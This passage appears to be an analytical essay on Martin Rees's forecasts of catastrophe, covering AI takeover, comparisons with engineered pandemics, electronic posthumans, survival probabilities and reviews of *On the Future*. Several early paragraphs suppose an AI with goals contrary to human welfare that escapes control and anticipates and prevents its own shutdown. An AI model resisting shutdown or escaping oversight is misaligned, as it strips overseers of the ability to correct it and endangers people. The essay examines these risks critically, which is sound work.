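In the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *We ask the experts*, a set of answers from 2013, Rees worried that computer networks might come to behave like a single brain "with goals that may be contrary to human welfare". When Carroll asked him about an AI that didn't share human values, he agreed that it might act against human interests and that, once it was connected to everyday devices, nobody could keep it "in its box". But he said the same was true of any machine. He saw no difference in principle between this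 and the misuse of other technologies, and he didn't worry much about it.

That is an answer, but not a very good one. People can live with faulty machines because they usually notice the fault and switch them off. A system that could anticipate being switched off, and had a reason to prevent it, would be a different kind of hazard from a faulty car. The comparison with misuse doesn't fit either, since nobody in Conn's example intends harm.

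The premise about design is also weaker than it looks. One of Rees's favourite examples is AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its engineers chose the rules and the aim of winning, but they didn't write its strategies. Training kept whatever helped it win, which is closer to natural selection than the phrase "intelligent design" suggests. The program has no wish to harm anyone, however ruthlessly it plays. The example shows only that designers can choose how to train a system without choosing everything it learns.

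None of this shows that a takeover is likely. The likelihood depends on how often developers will give powerful systems the wrong goals and whether they will notice in time. Rees's argument about aggression is irrelevant to both questions.

### Ranking AI against other dangers

Rees thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal, and credits the Future of Life Institute with recognising this. A powerful computer that "goes rogue" would be dangerous, but one that stayed under human control might help prevent other disasters, such as the misuse of biotechnology.

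This could be a reason to hurry or to wait. Suppose engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and a controlled AI would halve it. Getting the AI ten years earlier would reduce the total risk from pathogens by about five percentage points. If the rush raised the chance of losing control of the AI by more than that, waiting would be safer. Both numbers are invented, and people who disagree about how fast to develop AI often disagree about the real ones.

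Unlike Rees, Toby Ord ranks AI as a greater danger than engineered pandemics. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten for AI that doesn't share human values, and about one in thirty for engineered pandemics. AI therefore accounts for more than half of his overall estimate of one in six.

Rees and Ord may disagree partly because Rees is mainly concerned with severe setbacks, including temporary ones, and Ord with permanent losses. For example, if an engineered pandemic had a 20% chance of causing a severe setback this century, and one in fifty of these setbacks were permanent, the existential risk from pandemics would be 0.4%. If AI had only a 2% chance of causing a severe setback, but half of these were permanent, perhaps because the machines stayed in control, the existential risk from AI would be 1%. On these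 invented numbers, Rees would be right to worry more about pandemics and Ord about AI. But they also seem to disagree about how likely an AI takeover is.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), is even more pessimistic. According to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), Hubinger gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly ten times the yearly rate implied by Ord's figure for AI over a century, and Ord's figure also includes existential catastrophes short of extinction. Hubinger knows much more than Rees about how these systems work, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so this estimate, like Rees's fifty-fifty, is an informed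 guess.

The ranking also treats AI and biotechnology as separate dangers, but they now overlap. By 2022 Rees was saying that a small group "empowered by AI" might carry out a cyberattack that would once have needed a state. Anthropic has judged that its 2026 models can help people make known biological weapons, which raises the same problem in biotechnology, the field that worries Rees most. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, either ranking would have to count the disaster under both headings or choose one arbitrarily. Rees's low estimate of the danger from AI takeover is therefore a poor reason to neglect AI, even for someone who shares it.

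### Electronic descendants

Rees doubts that machines will seize power soon, but he expects them to dominate the distant future. In his 2019 lecture to the American Philosophical Society, he describes how this might happen. By 2100 a few thrill-seekers may be living on Mars, probably with private money. They will be badly adapted to the planet and out of reach of regulators on Earth, so they will have the motive and the freedom to alter their descendants with genetic engineering and electronic implants. Within a few centuries these descendants could be a new species. If they become wholly electronic, they won't need air, may prefer weightlessness and will live long enough to travel between the stars. Rees thinks deep space is where electronic minds may develop powers that humans can't imagine.

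Rees expects the change from humans to their successors to take centuries, rather than the thousands of centuries natural selection would need, because people would be designing those successors. His dates have stayed fairly vague. In 2015 he wrote that cautious people expected such changes to take centuries rather than decades, and in 2018 he spoke of two or three centuries. He told Lambert (2022), in *This could be our last century on Earth*, that humans seemed likely to begin the "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities" this century. These forecasts are compatible if the change starts soon and takes a long time to finish.

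Hanson disputes Rees's view of where posthumans would emerge. He argues that most economic activity will remain on Earth for a long time, because people and businesses benefit from being near one another. He also argues that posthuman abilities would bring great competitive advantages on Earth too. He suspects Rees of trying to reassure readers that they can avoid these changes by staying on Earth.

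Rees's own views on regulation support Hanson. In *Curtains For Us All?* (2017), Rees expects people on Earth to restrict genetic modification and electronic implants on ethical and safety grounds, which is partly why he looks to Mars. But he told Hulme that same year that "we'll be ineffective in regulating them". If so, an ambitious person wouldn't have to leave Earth to escape the rules. Settlers on Mars would still have a stronger motive to change their bodies. But companies are already building electronic minds on Earth, where the computers, engineers and customers are, so the first to surpass humans in most respects will probably appear here.

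Rees thinks that whether people should welcome such successors depends on whether they are conscious. Electronic minds might behave intelligently without experiencing anything. He calls such minds zombies and finds a future that belongs to them bleak, because nobody would be left to appreciate the beauty of the universe. But if they are conscious, he told Undark, we should "welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". He returned to the subject in The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside* (2025). According to the host's summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a richer and more diverse future, rather than to lose our species.

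This doesn't contradict his doubts about takeover, because people could give way to their successors willingly. But as Hanson points out, many people strongly disagree that they should, and Rees offers them little argument. Consciousness would make the machines' experiences matter morally, but those experiences might be miserable, and conscious machines could treat humans cruelly. Humans might also reasonably prefer to share the future with their successors instead of handing it over.

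Rees told Fridman that no empirical test could show whether an electronic mind is conscious, since an unconscious "zombie" could behave in exactly the same way. People would therefore have to decide whether to step aside without knowing if the machines are conscious, which is the question Rees thinks matters most.

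## Whether the 2018 assessment is more hopeful, and how the book was received

Undark asked Rees whether *On the Future* was more optimistic about humanity's survival than the 2003 book. Without answering yes or no, he said he thought it "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", but he expected "a bumpy ride through this century". He said people would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation, which would spread around an interconnected world.

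Rees had been saying much the same since 2003. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) recalled that he had never expected extinction but had thought people would be lucky to avoid "devastating setbacks". The 2018 book repeats this almost word for word, with "breakdowns" in place of "setbacks". The milder language is therefore no sign that he had recently become more hopeful. In fact, he writes in the book that the hazards humans create "are becoming more probable, and potentially more catastrophic, with each decade".

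### Whether Rees kept the fifty-fifty estimate

In a passage of the book quoted in Inside Higher Ed's review, Rees recalls his earlier conjecture that there was only a 50% chance of reaching 2100 "without a disastrous setback". The reviewer notes that he doesn't revise the figure. Cornwell (2018), in *Financial Times reviews 'On The Future'*, also thought Rees was "not about to renege on those queasy odds".

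Rees didn't withdraw the estimate, but he didn't quite restate it either, because he reported it as an opinion he had held in the past. The best evidence that he still held it is that, only a year before the book, he put the risk of a very severe setback at 50% or more. His wording in 2018 also fits that number, because people usually call an outcome lucky when they think it had less than an even chance.

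The recollection uses the milder version of the estimate, which Rees had been giving in interviews since 2003. This version concerns a setback to civilisation rather than its end.

Some journalists reported the old estimate as a new one. In October 2018, Salon ran an article, first published by Raw Story, under the headline *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving the 21st century*. The article drew on Rees's interview with Vox, but Illing, who conducted that interview, had attributed the odds to the 2003 book and applied them to civilisation rather than to the human race.

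### What fifteen quiet years show

By 2018, fifteen years had passed without a collapse or a nuclear war. It is natural to think that this should have made Rees more hopeful, but it should have done so only slightly. At a constant yearly risk of about 0.71%, which adds up to 50% by 2100, the chance of reaching 2018 safely was

(1 − 0.0071)¹⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90%,

and the chance of getting from 2018 to 2100 is

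(1 − 0.0071)⁸² ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

The improvement from 50% to 56% comes entirely from having fewer years left to survive, and doesn't mean the original estimate was too gloomy.

Testing the estimate itself requires a rival to compare it with. Suppose that someone in 2003 thought the risk up to 2100 was either 50% or 10%, and considered the two equally likely. If the risk was 10%, the chance of reaching 2018 safely was about 98%, compared with 90% if it was 50%. After fifteen safe years, the probability that the gloomier estimate is right falls from 50% to

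0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 0.48, or 48%.

Continuing the count to late 2026 lowers it to about 47%. (This treats covid-19 as falling short of a catastrophe. It was terrible, but it came nowhere near the nuclear war that Rees once used to describe a setback.)

The quiet years are even weaker evidence if the danger is growing, as Rees believes. Suppose the yearly risk was close to zero in 2003 and rises steadily, so that the total still reaches 50% by 2100. The chance of getting to 2018 safely was then about 98%, the same as under the 10% forecast, so surviving those years doesn't favor either forecast. The chance of surviving from 2018 to 2100 would be only 51%.

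Rees makes a similar point about the Cold War in the book. He agrees with the many people who say that nuclear deterrence worked, in a sense, but compares it to Russian roulette. Playing with one or two bullets in the cylinder is unwise even though the player will probably survive. He writes that he would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions to avoid certain Soviet dominance of Western Europe.

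Near misses are more informative than the absence of a disaster. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. His orders were to alert his superior, who could have triggered retaliation within minutes. Petrov guessed correctly that the system had malfunctioned; sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Counting only nuclear wars would make 1983 look like a safe year. To judge whether the years since 2003 were safer than Rees expected, one would need to know how many similar near misses occurred in laboratories, power grids and missile bases, and much of that information is probably secret.

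### Technical optimism and political pessimism

Asked in a Carnegie Council interview whether the human race would survive the century, Rees called himself "a technical optimist but a political pessimist". He thinks technology could give nine billion people a good life by 2050, but he doubts governments and companies will use it that way. In the House of Lords address, which UK Parliament published, he said the book tried to balance these two attitudes.

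One of his examples is golden rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies the raw material for vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that 40% of children under five in the developing world have too little of the vitamin, and this deficiency is the leading cause of childhood blindness. Scientists first developed the rice in the 1990s, but Rees says campaign groups, particularly Greenpeace, have impeded its cultivation. He thinks providing the world's poorest people with enough food and primary schooling is also readily achievable, and that the obstacles are mainly political.

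The slogan is slightly misleading because Rees doesn't blame only politics. He also expects technology to make it easier for a few people to cause a catastrophe, and even a well-run government might fail to stop them. He is therefore optimistic about how technology could help people, but not about all the effects it will have.

Rees's most open disagreement with Steven Pinker, who had bet against him on bioterror, was about progress. The disagreement was friendly, and the front pages of *On the Future* carry Pinker's praise for its "wisdom and humanity". Rees accepts that people today are healthier, better educated and longer-lived than their ancestors, and he credits technology with much of the improvement. He told Undark that he had two reasons for not sharing Pinker's optimism about the future.

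Rees repeats a point he had made about his bet with Steven Pinker, that a long run of gains can hide the danger of a rare disaster. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 50% chance that seventy years will pass without one. Excellent data on health and violence from those seventy years could show nothing but improvement. Rees is right about this, but the absence of catastrophes from the record also makes it hard to show that the risk is as high as 1%, so both men have to rely on judgement.

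His other reason is ethical. Rees argues that medieval people led miserable lives but nobody could have done much to improve them, while today the gap between how things are and how they could be is wider than ever. He claims that redistributing the wealth of the thousand richest people could transform the lives of the poorest billion, and that the failure to do this casts doubt on whether our institutions have made moral progress.

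The gap between what society could do and what it does is a poor measure of moral progress, though. In an invented example, medieval doctors could have saved 10 of every 100 sick children but saved only 2, while modern doctors could save 95 and do save 80. The gap has widened, since needless deaths have risen from 8 to 15 per 100, yet doctors now save 84% of the children they could save, compared with 20% before. The gap can grow even while conduct improves, if technology improves faster. Rees told Undark that popular campaigns had brought about gay rights and the abolition of slavery, which look very much like ethical progress.

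The claim about redistribution is also too simple. If the thousand richest people had $5 trillion between them, an invented but plausible figure, dividing it equally among the poorest billion would give each person $5,000. For someone living on $2 a day, that is almost seven years' income and could change a life. But it could happen only once, and Rees admits elsewhere in the book that aid is not enough without stability, good government and working infrastructure. The economist Robin Hanson objects that large-scale redistribution may not be feasible, and that it is odd to condemn an era because a different distribution might have made it better. Rees can reasonably reply that rich countries could do much more than they do, which is a strong moral complaint even if it doesn't show that people used to be better.

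### How reviewers read the book

Reviewers disagreed about how cheerful the book was. In January 2019 *The Economist* called it "more sanguine" than its predecessor and noted its emphasis on the benefits of technology. But in the same passage the magazine mistook the 2003 estimate for a risk of extinction. That error makes the earlier book seem bleaker than it was, and so explains part of the apparent change.

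Others also found the book hopeful. Kirkus Reviews called it "cautiously optimistic", provided people use science wisely, and Foreword Reviews thought Rees "unexpectedly positive overall". Publishers Weekly praised its "words of hope", but its review covers clean energy, gene editing, automation and space travel without mentioning nuclear weapons, cyberattack or engineered pathogens, and the book is much easier to find hopeful with those left out. Whipple (2018), in *Sunday Times reviews 'On The Future'*, was more balanced, writing that Rees had gone "from doom-monger to tempered-pessimism-monger".

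The 2018 book is more hopeful in tone. It says more about what technology could achieve, and its title no longer suggests that the end is near. But Rees's forecast had changed much less. He told the Sunday Times, in an interview that CSER reproduces, that people would be lucky to escape "at least some catastrophic setbacks".

Ahuja (2018), in *Reasons to be cheerless*, was struck by the contrast between the book's grim subject and its calm manner. She called Rees "an affable doom merchant" who delivers his warnings as if chatting at a cocktail party. She attributed his calm to "no special affection for humanity", since he seems untroubled by the thought that machines will replace us, hopes that the population will fall and is unsentimental about people who don't yet exist.

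Ahuja is partly right but goes too far. Rees discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a disaster that kills 90% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second might be incomparably worse because it would also prevent billions or trillions of future lives. Rees is wary of this argument and calls such reasoning "intellectual games about 'possible people'", which supports Ahuja's point about the unborn. But Rees then says that the end of the human story would sadden most people alive today, and he wants governments to protect children who will live into the next century. His hope for a smaller population after 2050 also reflects concern for people's lives, which he thinks overcrowding and the loss of green space would make worse.

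Ahuja's political criticism is stronger. Rees suggests that nations may have to give up more sovereignty to international bodies like the World Health Organization. She found this "surprisingly naive" at a time when populist movements were turning against such institutions. Rees told Undark, however, that governments would prioritize long-term problems only under pressure from "a popular crusade". In the book he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but concedes that it worked because affordable substitutes existed. He can therefore explain how cooperation might come about, but has little reason to expect it on harder problems.

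*The perils of not thinking ahead* (Stanley, 2019), written by a historian of science for *Physics Today*, treats the book as a plea for people to plan further ahead and to consider how much they are willing to let their grandchildren suffer for their own benefit, rather than as a book about prediction. Stanley admired Rees's modesty, and noted that if the main problems are political, a scientist's expertise is of limited use in forecasting.

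This is probably the most sympathetic way to read the book, since the case for planning ahead holds whether the risk is 50% or 10%. But how much is worth spending depends on the size of the risk. For asteroids, Rees multiplies the probability of an impact by the damage it would do, and concludes that a few hundred million dollars a year would be a sensible insurance premium. He can't do the same for engineered pathogens or cyberattacks because he doesn't know the probabilities, so a government that accepted his whole argument still wouldn't know how much to spend on guarding against them.

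### The critics

Hanson wrote the harshest review, on Overcoming Bias, complaining that Rees "whizzes past dozens of topics" without giving detailed arguments and that famous reviewers had fawned over the result. Some of the praise was lavish, with the New York Journal of Books calling the book a "condensed masterpiece". Hanson also pointed out that Rees himself warns in the book against eminent old scientists who overreach by moving into other fields. Stanley liked the book far more, but he also thought it was too short to explain many of the scientific issues.

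Covid-19 bore out one of Hanson's objections. Rees had predicted that social order would break down before a pandemic had infected 1% of the population, but Hanson expected it to survive infection at that level.

He also disputes Rees's claim that this is the first century in which one species can determine the planet's future, because humans have been changing the climate and other species for a very long time. Rees could reply that the power to destroy a continent's cities in an afternoon is recent, but people acquired it in the twentieth century, as his own account of the Cuban missile crisis makes clear. This century is therefore not the first, though it may well be more dangerous than the previous one.

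Rees says that people who care about future generations shouldn't discount benefits to them at the rate a property developer would use for an office building. Hanson answers that office buildings provide future benefits too, so anyone who values the future more should do so in every decision. A dollar invested at 5% a year in 2018 would grow to about $55 by 2100, but to only a little over $2 at 1%. A government that chose the second investment because it had a green label could leave future generations much poorer. This objection is serious if someone really does invest the dollar and pass on the proceeds, and if money can make up for the damage, which seems doubtful for a loss like that of the Greenland ice cap.

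The science journalist John Horgan challenged the optimistic side of Rees's outlook in *The Twilight of Science's High Priests*, a modified version of his Wall Street Journal review of *On the Future* and Stephen Hawking's last book. Horgan thought both books resembled relics of a golden age when the public revered scientists. He wrote that Hawking and Rees regret that people now distrust science but fail to mention that scientists are partly responsible. In 2005 the statistician John Ioannidis argued that most published research findings are false, and other researchers have since failed to reproduce many results, especially in research on cancer and psychiatric drugs. Horgan also complained that physicists spend their time on string theory and multiple universes, which no plausible experiment could detect.

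Rees sent a reply, which Horgan printed below the article. He thought Horgan was too gloomy. He agreed that particle physics had made little progress lately, but said that astronomy, genetics and neuroscience were doing very well. He thought it unfair to accuse him of triumphalism about fundamental physics, since he had tried to play down "armchair theory" and had written that the main challenges lay in biology and other complex subjects. He also pointed out that the book discusses commercial pressure and the ageing of the research profession.

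This answers the complaint about physics well, since that complaint has little to do with whether science can feed people or cure them. But Rees did not address the failures to reproduce medical research, which matter more to his case because his technical optimism depends on new treatments working. The best evidence for his side came later, with the rapid development of several highly effective covid-19 vaccines, which he cites in the 2021 preface.
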